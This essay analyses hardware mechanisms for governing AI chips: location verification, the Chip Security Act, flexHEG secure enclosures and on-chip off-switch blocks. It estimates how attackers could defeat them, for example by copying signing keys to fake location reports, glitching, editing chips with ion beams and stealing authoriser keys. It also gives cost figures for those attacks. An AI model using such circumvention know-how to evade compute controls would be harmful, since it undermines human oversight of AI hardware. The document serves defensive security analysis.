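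Delays therefore can't make a distant chip look close. They only enlarge the area in which it might be, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume the chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. This partly answers critics' objection, relayed in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that attackers could fool location checks with proxies or artificial delays. Those tricks might work against a system that looks up internet addresses or treats every delay as a true distance, but they don't defeat an upper limit on distance based on the speed of light.

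The limit is crude, however, because internet traffic is slower than light and takes indirect routes. A regulator who wants a smaller circle has to estimate distance from typical delays, and a chip with an unusually fast connection can then appear closer than it is. If the regulator assumes 60 km per millisecond and the connection achieves 90 (invented figures), a chip 900 km away seems to be 600 km away. Using many landmarks and repeated measurements makes this harder to do consistently. Some published protocols also tolerate a certain share of compromised landmarks.

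CSIS points out that a missing reply is weak evidence that anyone has moved a chip, because cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons. A regulator that treated every missing reply as smuggling would accuse many honest owners, but excusing missing replies would make it easy for smugglers to explain theirs. Petrie's licences avoid this problem because the owner of a disconnected chip can request one by sending in the chip's identity number, even by email.

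But the most serious weakness is that the owner may be able to copy the chip's private key to another device. The timing of a reply shows where it came from, but the signature shows only that the device that sent it has the key. The owner could therefore leave the other device in Singapore to answer the landmarks while the chip works elsewhere. More landmarks and better measurements wouldn't help, because they would only locate the other device more accurately. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the scheme needs chips whose owners cannot read the keys inside them.

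That requirement is absolute, so it doesn't specify how much an attacker should have to spend. A measurable version might require extracting the keys from 1,000 chips to cost at least $20 million. The number of chips matters because a smuggler has to extract each chip's key separately, provided the manufacturer gave every chip a different key and no flaw exposes them all.

If a regulator renews the licences of any chip that passes its location check, a smuggler with a copied key could pass the check and receive genuine licences for a chip in a forbidden country, without attacking the meter or the throttling. In such a system, the tamper-resistance target for the key has to be at least as demanding as the target for the licence.

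CSIS estimates that the firmware for location checks would cost under $1 million, and that a network of 100 to 500 landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per landmark. At those prices, a basic check would be cheap compared with the chips it covers. The estimates cover only the defenders' costs, not what an attacker would have to spend to defeat a check.

### The Chip Security Act

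Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That draft would have required location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then have studied further features, including protection against tampering, and the government could have required these features within two years. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of tampering.

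CSIS objects that the draft doesn't specify how to verify a chip's location if its trusted execution environment is compromised, or what would happen to users who faked their signals. The order of the two phases worsens the first gap, because location checks would have taken effect before the government decided whether to require tamper protection. At first, the checks would have relied on whatever protection the chips already had. CSIS recommends an independent review by NIST before the government mandates any on-chip control.

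The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). ZDNet Korea calls the bill light-touch regulation. Companies would not have to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, some existing security practices could count towards compliance, and the Commerce Secretary could waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

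The Chip Security Act's central provision gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require that exported chips have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted them to countries of concern. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

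This requirement doesn't set a measurable standard. "Reliable" could mean catching 99 diverted chips in 100 or 60 in 100, and the requirement doesn't specify an attacker or how much tampering must cost them. It also ties feasibility to the day of enactment. If hardened chips need 18 months to four years of development, as CNAS estimated, a company could argue that they weren't feasible on that day. The bill also directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, as Asianet Newsable reports, so stronger requirements might come later.

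The bill also lets the Commerce Department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that "periodic" visits need not be random, and that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. This seems right. The choice of mechanism also affects how much tamper resistance the chip needs. Inspections might require none, whereas signed location reports require a key that the owner can't copy. A single standard for "reliable verification" would have to compare the two, perhaps by the share of diverted chips that each would reveal within a given time.

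Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the package. A separate Commerce Department rule from November restricts Chinese firms' access to clusters of chips that could train advanced models. An owner can provide that access by renting out the chips without moving them.

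In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Even if his account is accurate, a company may be able to report a chip's location without being able to stop a determined owner from falsifying the report.

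Nvidia has since announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits, Eastland reports. The software should help find chips that a careless or minimally adversarial customer no longer holds. Its value against a customer willing to tamper depends on whether the chip's own hardware signs the location reports and how much it would cost to extract the signing key.

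## Secure enclosures for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A chip's owner could fake signed location reports by copying the key, or get around a licence by keeping the counter from advancing. The flexHEG proposal would protect keys, counters and rules together by sealing the AI chip and its memory in a secure enclosure with a second, simpler processor. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, later commissioned a three-part report, published in April 2025. Part I, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, is an overview, and Part II is the technical report by Petrie and Aarne. Part III, Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers uses between states, such as treaties.

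The second processor is the *guarantee processor*, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and checks whether the chip follows a set of rules. For example, a rule might limit how much computation a developer may use to train one model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its own chip performs. When the chip sends results to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its count, so the receiving side has a record of how much computation went into the data. Once training reaches the limit, the processors can block it from continuing. They can also sign a statement that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, which the developer can show to a regulator without revealing the model.

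A separate processor makes auditing easier, because it can be small and open-source while the AI chip's design stays secret. It needn't be very fast. Petrie and Aarne think it would be useful even if it could recheck the work of only one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Governments that distrust each other's factories could scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design, or install three from different manufacturers and use the majority vote.

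But the rest of the design depends on the enclosure, because an owner who can reach the connections between the two processors may be able to feed the guarantee processor false data or bypass it.

### From unbreakable to expensive

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, sets the strictest version of the security requirement, under which any bypass of the compliance check must leave the device "permanently inoperable". Its suggested design detects intrusion with a mesh of conductors in the casing, like the meshes in modules certified under FIPS 140, and then destroys the chip. Batteries would keep the sensors running during shipment and power cuts, and a complete loss of power could also trigger destruction.

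The memo's requirement is so strict partly because nobody would be checking the chips. One attraction of the proposal was that governments could do without chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. Without inspectors, however, the enclosure has to withstand every attack by itself, and a successful attack might never be detected.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, dated 23 August 2024, already set a softer requirement. They kept the memo's standard as an ideal but added a "somewhat easier goal" of making circumvention "so costly, per-device, that it is not worthwhile". Random inspections could provide further assurance. They thought it unclear whether states could break the best existing enclosures, and they left how to assess the security of a finished flexHEG device to future research.

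By April 2025 the original vision looked infeasible, at least for early versions. It would require trust that the physical protection and the update process were essentially flawless, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls it implausible that anyone could justify such trust before the technology was widely used. Inspectors would therefore probably have to examine early devices from time to time, and to find them they would need a registry of owners and locations, which the vision in the memo was meant to make unnecessary.

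The same overview still calls for enclosures that could resist "even highly-motivated nation states". In the technical report, Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably compromise the best enclosures available now. These positions are compatible if the first describes a future product and the second describes today's. But in eight months the assessment of whether states could compromise existing enclosures went from "unclear" to "likely", and Petrie and Aarne cite no new attack or test to explain the change.

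It was sensible to change the target from an unbreakable enclosure to one that is expensive to break, because a red team can at least try to measure that cost. But a standard based on cost needs a figure, or nobody can tell whether an enclosure meets it.

### Detecting an intruder and reacting

A typical tamper-responsive enclosure has fine conductors running back and forth through its wall and a circuit inside that constantly measures their electrical properties, which change if the wall is damaged. Another design sends radio signals around the inside and monitors how they change, but the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite has been tested only against metal probes. Additional sensors can detect unusual heat, radiation, laser light or voltages. If each sensor can trigger the response independently, an attacker gains little by disabling just one.

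The sensors also have to tolerate ordinary conditions in a data centre. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be infrequent but do not give a rate. They consider a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent acceptable in a typical case, which implies a rough limit. If every false alarm destroys a chip and chips stay in use for four years, losing between one chip in 400 and one in 200 each year would use up the whole allowance and leave no money for the enclosure itself. For a cluster of 16,000 chips, that is 40 to 80 chips a year.

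Once the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure has to react. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that the operator can investigate any that goes silent. Where the enclosure has to disable the chip as well as erase its keys, they describe three ways to do it:

- Capacitors could release a damaging surge of voltage into the chip. This needs no change to the main chip and so suits existing designs.
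- Thousands or millions of one-time switches inside the chip could permanently change state and stop it working. Manufacturers would have to design these in from the start.
- A reactive material on the chip's surface could burn out critical parts. This is the most experimental of the three.

An enclosure that derives its secret key from its own physical irregularities doesn't need active sensing. Damaging the enclosure prevents the chip from signing reports, but it stops the chip from computing only if the key also unlocks something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the unlocked firmware only once to use it on every chip, and that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. An attack that seemed to require physical work on each of 10,000 enclosures would then have a large fixed cost and a fairly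 small cost per device.

Self-destruction also creates a risk for honest owners, because a hostile state that could trigger it remotely might destroy a rival's entire fleet of AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes to prevent this by keeping the detection and response system self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, which has to communicate with the outside world.

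### Chip, board, tray or rack

An enclosure could surround a single chip, the circuit board that holds it, a tray of several accelerators or a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne even mention treating an entire data centre as one enclosure. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but they have two disadvantages, which the table illustrates. Its calculations assume that 5 per cent of accelerators fail each year, independently of one another, and that opening any enclosure undetected costs $5,000 on top of the fixed cost. Both figures are invented. The tray and rack sizes are those of Nvidia's NVL72 system.

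| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Enclosures to open for 10,000 accelerators | Cost of opening them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 | 5% | 10,000 | $50 million |
| Tray | 4 | 19% | 2,500 | $12.5 million |
| Rack | 72 | 98% | 139 | $695,000 |

A rack-sized enclosure would give an attacker access to 72 accelerators with one break-in. Opening each rack would therefore have to cost $360,000 to impose the same $50 million cost as individual enclosures. That might be achievable, since a rack leaves more money and space for protection than a single board does. But a rack also has more surface to protect and more places where flaws could occur.

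Secure enclosures make repairs harder for the operator. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. Many such faults need only a restart, but some require a technician to replace a part. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could open a closed enclosure, because an attacker could disguise tampering as maintenance. One solution is to seal in spare accelerators and keep the system running after a few failures. This is easier in the NVL72, where the accelerators communicate through central switches, than in the grid layout of Google's chips, where one failed device disrupts the routes between the others.

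A small enclosure makes repair easier, since an operator can replace a sealed accelerator whole, but it leaves more of the wiring exposed, so the guarantee processors would have to encrypt more traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, for an H100, encrypting the links to the wider network would take about 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing power, the fast links between accelerators about 3 per cent, and all traffic to memory about 11 per cent. Most of the fast links stay inside an enclosure built around a rack, but not inside one built around each accelerator. Encrypting them could alone exceed the cost allowance for a typical case, though dedicated encryption hardware might reduce the computing power needed.

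Heat makes AI chips harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts, far more than the cryptographic modules that most existing enclosures were designed for. The enclosure wall can go between the chip and its cooler, but it then has to be thin and conduct heat very well. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues calculate that pushing 700 watts from an H100-sized chip through two centimetres of copper would make the chip 42°C hotter than the outside surface. At 1,200 watts through the same area, the difference would be about 73°C.

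The other option is to put the cooler inside the enclosure. Air cooling then requires openings in the enclosure, perhaps filled with a metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. Petrie and colleagues think designers can probably solve the heat problem, but they add that specific designs still need thermal calculations.

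The boundary also determines when protection begins. Manufacturers could add a chip-sized enclosure early in production, but a rack-sized one only much later. Until then, a thief could divert bare accelerators and use them without any guarantee processor. The interim report describes this as a major potential downside of putting the guarantee processor on a separate chip, unless the accelerator cannot run without that processor.

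### Design goals 6 and 7

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for a complete flexHEG system. Goal 6 is protection against non-invasive attacks, which work without opening the hardware, such as by exploiting a firmware flaw. Goal 7 is resistance to invasive, or physical, attacks, with tamper evidence against covert adversaries and permanent disablement of the hardware against overt ones.

Another goal is for the system to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a major round of data-centre construction. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be tolerable, rising to 5 per cent if regulations require the system and 20 per cent if it has high-level support. On a $30,000 chip, these increases would be $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. The true allowance would be somewhat larger, because the goal concerns the cost of the whole data centre.

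Goals 6 and 7 give no figures for the attacker's budget, the time to break, the number of chips or the chance of detection. The closest figure is the millisecond response of active sensing, which is only a reaction time. An engineer can therefore rule out a $10,000 enclosure as too expensive, but can't tell whether a $500 one is strong enough.

An appendix on threats gets closer to a target. It describes four situations in which someone might attack a flexHEG system.

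| Situation | Attacker | People involved | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | An AI company acting covertly | A few trusted employees | A few devices, or flaws that leave little trace |
| Verifying a treaty | A state acting covertly | Possibly hundreds of specialists | As many devices as it can hide |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may break it openly | Possibly thousands of experts | Thousands or millions of devices |
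| Protecting AI systems | Outside thieves or rogue employees | No figure | One device may be enough |

The first estimate may be too low. Petrie and Aarne reason that a company would involve only a few people for fear of whistleblowers, and could pass off a few tampered devices as lost. But in their own example, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, dozens of employees helped to make cars pass tests they should have failed. A company can evidently keep a secret among more than a few people for some time, so a cautious target for domestic regulation would be resistance to a team of dozens.

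If each specialist costs $300,000 a year including equipment (an invented figure), five employees cost $1.5 million a year, 300 state specialists cost $90 million and 3,000 experts cost $900 million. The largest budget is 600 times the smallest, so a single enclosure is unlikely to suit every situation. Petrie and Aarne would also have to say how long each team works, because an enclosure that resists a thousand experts for a week might not resist them for three years.

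### Secure enough for whom

Petrie and Aarne don't expect an enclosure to stop every attack. In their view, it is secure enough if "the cost of circumvention outweighs the benefits for most actors in most circumstances". For an owner who wants to unlock a fleet, the condition is roughly:

fixed cost + (number of chips × per-device cost) + expected penalty > value of the unlocked chips

The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by what the owner would lose if caught. Petrie and Aarne don't give numbers for any of these terms, and they call the per-device cost "difficult to estimate".

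Sometimes the test works without an estimate of that cost. Suppose unlocking its chips is worth $50 million to a company, and being caught would cost it $2 billion. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $200 million, which exceeds the gain even if tampering costs nothing. The authority then needs a good estimate of the chance of detection instead. For someone stealing model weights from one device, nearly all the expense is the fixed cost, and the cost of attacking further devices hardly matters.

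The per-device cost is decisive when a state openly breaks a treaty, because the state has already accepted the penalty, wants to unlock as many chips as possible, and can spread the fixed cost over a very large fleet. Applying the test here requires at least a lower limit on the per-device cost. Petrie and Aarne also have the least confidence in current enclosures in this situation.

An authority can still use the test without knowing what an attack would cost per chip, by calculating the cost above which tampering stops being profitable. Suppose a state would gain $2 billion from unlocking 50,000 chips and needs $500 million to develop an attack (invented figures). Tampering is then profitable unless unlocking each chip costs more than $30,000. A red team only has to find out whether it can unlock chips for less than that, which is much easier than working out the exact cost of an attack.

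The gain to the state is also hard to estimate. If it were $100 billion, the required cost of defeating an enclosure would rise to about $2 million per chip, which no enclosure seems likely to achieve. But a state wouldn't pay $2 million to unlock a chip if it could get an unrestricted one for less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a state with its own chip industry could gradually leave an agreement by making ordinary chips again. Such a state would break an enclosure mainly to save time while new production starts up. Once breaking the enclosure costs more than that time is worth, strengthening it further wouldn't deter the state any more. A state without a chip industry lacks this alternative and might pay far more.

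The phrase "most actors" is also a problem because attackers differ greatly in how many chips they own. An enclosure could deter 95 of 100 owners and still leave most of the world's computing power unprotected if the other five were the largest. For a treaty between two rival powers, deterring "most actors" may mean very little, since those two could be the exceptions. A better target would state what share of chips must belong to owners who have no reason to tamper.

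Petrie and Aarne then give policymakers a weaker test, which is whether violations are difficult and detectable enough to "alter the cost-benefit calculation". Almost any obstacle alters that calculation a little, so the first test, which requires the costs to exceed the benefits, is the better standard.

The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees cites the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made secret violations harder without perfect verification. But the Soviet Union, the state that most needed deterring, ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

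The evidence on existing enclosures is thin. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest FIPS 140 rating, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Their makers publish little about how the protection works, probably because secrecy makes attacks harder. FlexHEG can't rely on secrecy to the same degree, because rival governments are supposed to audit the design before they trust it. Publishing the details would spare attackers some research and so reduce the fixed cost of developing an attack. A published design may therefore hold up less well than the record of secret enclosures suggests.

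### Plans, funding and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne propose a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million, and the first of its four projects is an enclosure. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce something usable in one to three years. The team would study how data centres do maintenance, then test seals, locks and cameras like those that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some of those seals have reportedly been compromised, but it would be harder to defeat them undetected on a large share of a data centre's accelerators.

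The project is modest partly because of the 2027 deadline. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into new accelerators would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, this would have taken until at least about the end of 2028. Seals and cameras, by contrast, can be added to equipment already in place.

The planned enclosure would be tamper-evident, so it is meant for the two situations where the attacker wants to stay hidden. Petrie and Aarne give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights. Companies may well do so, but a commercial enclosure might only erase the weights and keys, which wouldn't be enough to enforce an operating licence. Defence against states that tamper openly could become a separate project, perhaps run by governments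 with access to classified research.

The team would have to provide evidence that its design is secure, ideally including an attack by an outside red team, but Petrie and Aarne don't specify what result would count as a pass. Attackers could also put in far more work than the team, since 300 state specialists would complete ten person-years of work in about 12 days. The comparison is a little unfair to the team, because the project would build on decades of earlier work on enclosures. Still, a five-person red team working for a month would reveal very little about what those specialists could do.

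The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered an estimated $1 million to $4 million for research on the design in its 2024 call for grant applications, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*. Applicants could build prototypes, try to break components or challenge the assumptions behind the idea. The fund accepted that a state might succeed in a physical attack, and required only that the attack be expensive enough to be "unattractive". It noted that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so an enclosure could achieve this by forcing an attacker to do expensive work with a high failure rate on each chip.

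These are the right quantities to measure, but the call doesn't specify how expensive the work should be or how high the failure rate should be. Applicants were to write their own success criteria, so two teams could both succeed with enclosures of very different strength. The call does set a numerical goal for technology readiness, a scale of how close an invention is to practical use. Components were to move from levels 2–4 to level 6 or 7, but a component can reach a high level on that scale and still be easy to break.

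In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on an early demonstration unit that would not meet all the security requirements but would give researchers something to improve on. It would use standard parts and cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor.

A later prototype tested only the final step of a tamper response, destroying the chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025), a conference talk about work partly funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, describes eight trials with commercially available industrial parts. Four trials destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and the other three were ineffective or had unclear results. The set-up changed between trials, so the results show that some arrangements can work but don't provide a failure rate for any of them.

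The speaker called the approach suitable for "immediate deployment". That seems premature, because containment and certification for safe transport had still to be done, and data-centre staff would have to handle these devices every day. The trials also did not include sensors or anyone trying to prevent the destruction.

Engineers can measure how reliable a tamper response is and use the result to estimate an attacker's cost per unlocked chip. Suppose every attempt to open an enclosure sets off the sensors, and the chip inside is worth $30,000. If the response destroys the chip nine times in ten, the attacker loses an average of nine chips, worth $270,000, for each one unlocked. If it works 99 times in 100, the loss is about $3 million per unlocked chip, before staff and equipment. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a response is at least 99 per cent reliable, testers would need about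 300 successes in a row with the same design. The calculation leaves out attackers who avoid setting off the sensors, and estimating how often they would succeed requires a red team.

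## Off-switches spread across the chip

An enclosure puts the keys, counters and rules behind one barrier, so an attacker who gets through it undetected can reach them all. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) instead describes a design in which the AI chip itself contains thousands of small circuits called *security blocks*. Each block independently checks for a valid operating licence and controls a small but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, which stops when the licence runs out.

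In most of computer security, an attacker needs to succeed only once, so the defender has to stop every attack. Petrie argues that thousands of independent locks give the defender the advantage instead, because the attacker has to get past all of them without breaking the chip. A physical attack on one point might have been enough to defeat his earlier firmware licence.

### One block's cycle

Each block keeps a *usage allowance*, the number of operations it may still let through. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so every block starts out locked. It then goes through the following cycle:

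1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, which serves as a challenge.
2. The chip's owner forwards the challenge to the authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the challenge with its private key. The signed reply is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which is part of its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
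5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work until it receives another licence.

An owner cannot use a licence twice because each licence is valid only for the random challenge it was issued for. A block therefore does not need permanent memory to record used licences, as the firmware design did. Petrie estimates the chance that a new challenge matches any of the trillions of earlier ones at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

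The block also holds no secret, so someone who examined every transistor would find only the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. The circuits that carry messages to and from the blocks don't need much protection either, because an owner who interferes with them mainly stops licences from reaching the chip.

A block's essential work can be as simple as adding numbers, or sending data left or right depending on the first digit of the data's address. If enough of these small steps stop, the chip's results are useless. Petrie suggests placing the security transistors right next to the ones that do the useful work, so that anyone who alters the security transistors risks ruining the others.

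### Counting physical changes

Petrie names an attacker, the covert $1 billion project to unlock 10,000 or more chips, but he doesn't calculate whether $1 billion would be enough. His design's target is instead the number of separate physical changes an attacker must make to each chip. A chip with 10,000 blocks would require at least 10,000 changes, and possibly more, because he also suggests giving each block duplicate counters so that one change wouldn't defeat it.

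An auditor can check such a target by counting blocks in the chip's layout, without attacking the chip. Estimating how much time or money an attack would take also requires a figure for each change, which the paper doesn't give. It cites research on focused ion beam tools, which can edit finished chips, and notes that features on the most advanced chips are too small for most common tools to resolve. This is a good reason to expect the edits to be slow and unreliable, but it isn't enough to estimate how long they would take or how often they would fail.

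Suppose each change takes 10 minutes (an invented figure) and the attacker makes them one after another:

10,000 changes × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days per chip

Unlocking 10,000 chips would then take about 1,900 years of continuous work on one workstation, or four years on 475. Anderson puts the cost of a focused ion beam workstation at $100 an hour, so the work would cost about $167,000 per chip and $1.67 billion for the fleet, which exceeds the project's $1 billion budget.

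The same arithmetic gives the longest each change can take within a given budget. Even with no fixed cost, a $1 billion project can spend at most $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. At Anderson's price, that buys 1,000 hours per chip, or six minutes per change. A red team would therefore only have to find out whether a change takes more or less than six minutes. The limit is probably lower, since a tool precise enough for the newest chips should cost more than $100 an hour, and developing the attack would use part of the budget.

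Automation could make the same number of blocks much cheaper to defeat. Chips of the same model normally share a layout, so finding the blocks is mostly a fixed cost, and a machine could repeat the changes on every further chip. At 10 seconds per change, each chip would take 28 hours and cost about $2,800, one-sixtieth of the earlier figure.

Failed changes may be a bigger obstacle than slow ones. The next table uses invented success rates and assumes that failures are independent and that one failed change ruins a $30,000 chip.

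| Success rate of each change | Chips that survive 10,000 changes | Value of chips ruined per chip unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| 99.999% | 90% | $3,200 |
| 99.99% | 37% | $52,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 22,000 | $664 million |

Even an attacker precise enough to fail only once in a thousand changes has almost no chance of unlocking a chip. This is the best argument for the design, and it holds even if automation makes each change quick and cheap.

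But it depends on how many blocks the attacker has to defeat. Petrie writes in his introduction that the attacker must get around "every single" block, but later that they must disable "the majority". If a chip can still do useful work with some of its blocks locked or damaged, more chips would survive than the table shows, and the attacker would lose less on ruined ones. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that every path through the chip passes several blocks. A target would also have to state how much of its normal performance a chip must recover to count as unlocked.

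The number of blocks isn't settled either. The paper's area estimate uses 10,000 per chip, but its estimate of how many licences the authoriser will issue uses 1,000. With 1,000 blocks, the 69 days fall to seven, and an attacker who fails at one change in a thousand would unlock 37 per cent of chips, not one in 22,000.

### One flaw in every block

The multiplication works only if each block takes separate effort to defeat. As with the firmware licence, a thief who stole the authoriser's private key could unlock every chip without physically changing any of them. Petrie again suggests requiring several parties to approve licences, and also suggests giving different batches of chips different keys. An authoriser responsible for a million chips would need more than 100 keys to keep the number of chips unlocked by one stolen key below Petrie's threshold of 10,000.

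Building the public key into the circuit stops an owner from substituting another key, but it also stops the authoriser from replacing the key pair if the private key is stolen. A stolen key could therefore unlock its batch of chips for as long as they were useful.

A mistake in the block's design would be repeated in all of the thousands of copies on each chip. A weakness in the signature method, which a future quantum computer might exploit, would also affect every copy. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip. Some would use other signature methods, and some would share a secret key with the authoriser. Others would use no cryptography and would check that a licence contains the right parts of a long secret.

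For blocks without cryptography, he estimates that after five years of licences an attacker might have seen half of the secret and would need about a year to guess a valid reply, because the block is designed to respond slowly. This is the paper's only estimate of a time to break, and it doesn't cover physical changes. Adding blocks wouldn't lengthen the time much, since an attacker could guess against all of them at once.

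Mixing the designs helps only if enough blocks still work after a flaw defeats one of them. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks. If four designs are equally common, 7,500 blocks remain after one design fails, and changing them at 10 minutes each would take 52 days. If 9,900 blocks shared the flawed design, changing the remaining 100 would take about 17 hours. A useful target would therefore count the blocks that still work after the worst single flaw, rather than the total.

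Even a good mixture wouldn't help if one authoriser stored all the keys and shared secrets together and a thief took them all. The blocks that use shared secrets also lose an advantage of the main design, because they contain something worth extracting. Petrie would make each secret unique, so that extracting one block's secret wouldn't unlock the others.

*Glitching* attacks briefly disturb a circuit to try to make it skip a check. Petrie considers glitches against a single circuit unreliable and expects thousands of separate circuits to make success much less likely. That holds only if one disturbance can't affect many circuits in the same way, so he would randomise the timing of their checks.

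States can also tamper with chips before anyone buys them. Ansari thinks this is a more serious threat than editing finished chips one at a time, because a back door added during design or manufacture can spread through a whole production run. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. If 1 per cent of chips had the back door, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of including one, and they would still have to recognise the back door when they saw it.

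### The size of a block

More blocks mean more work for the attacker, but they also take up space that the manufacturer could use for computing. Petrie estimates that checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Their share of the chip's area should be similar if they are packed about as densely as the rest of the chip.

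Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protection against glitches and *side-channel attacks*, which infer secrets from signals such as power use, takes considerable space. He doesn't estimate how much larger a protected block would be.

Petrie's paper already answers part of this objection. A block that stores only a public key has no secret for a side channel to reveal, so it can do without the most expensive protection. But an attacker who uses a glitch to skip the check doesn't need a secret. Petrie suggests glitch detectors against such attacks and duplicate counters against physical edits, but he doesn't count the transistors that either would use.

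The 9,000-gate estimate is also too narrow before any protection is added, because it is based on only part of a signature check. It comes from Wenger and Hutter's *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (2011), which reports a processor the size of 8,958 gates performing a point multiplication, the main calculation in the check. *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations*, also by Wenger and Hutter, reports sizes for both tasks on two slightly different processors. Point multiplication alone took 9,301 or 11,579 gates, and a complete signature check took 16,618 or 15,747.

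At four transistors per gate, a complete check needs 63,000 to 66,000 transistors, well over the 40,000 for the entire block. A modern version might be larger still, because these processors used keys of at most 192 bits and 256 bits are common today. Speed is less of a concern, because a block might need only a licence or two a day and the slower processor took about 1.4 million clock cycles per check, or 14 milliseconds at a modest 100 million cycles a second.

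The blocks that store secret keys do need side-channel protection. The standard cipher AES, which Petrie proposes for some of them, gives an idea of how much circuitry this adds. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues built an unprotected version in 2,400 gates. A version with basic side-channel protection takes about 6,000, two and a half times as many, according to Gross, Mangard and Korak in *An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order*. That is only 24,000 transistors, so the cipher circuits for 10,000 such blocks would occupy 0.3 per cent of an H100.

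A pessimistic estimate would assume that the complete signature check also grew two and a half times. A block would then need about 166,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up 2.1 per cent of the chip. A manufacturer that kept to 1 per cent could fit about 4,800 blocks, which would cut the example's 69 days to 33. Ansari is probably right that the block is too small, but the design can accommodate a much larger one by using more chip area or fewer blocks.

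### Honest owners and manufacturers

Putting many off-switch blocks on a chip makes it harder to attack, but can also hurt honest owners by making accidental failures more likely. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year (an invented figure) and one failure ruined the chip, an operator would lose about 1 per cent of its chips annually, or 160 out of 16,000. Petrie thinks manufacturers can control this risk as they do for the many other circuits on a chip. They could also design chips to tolerate a few failed blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat.

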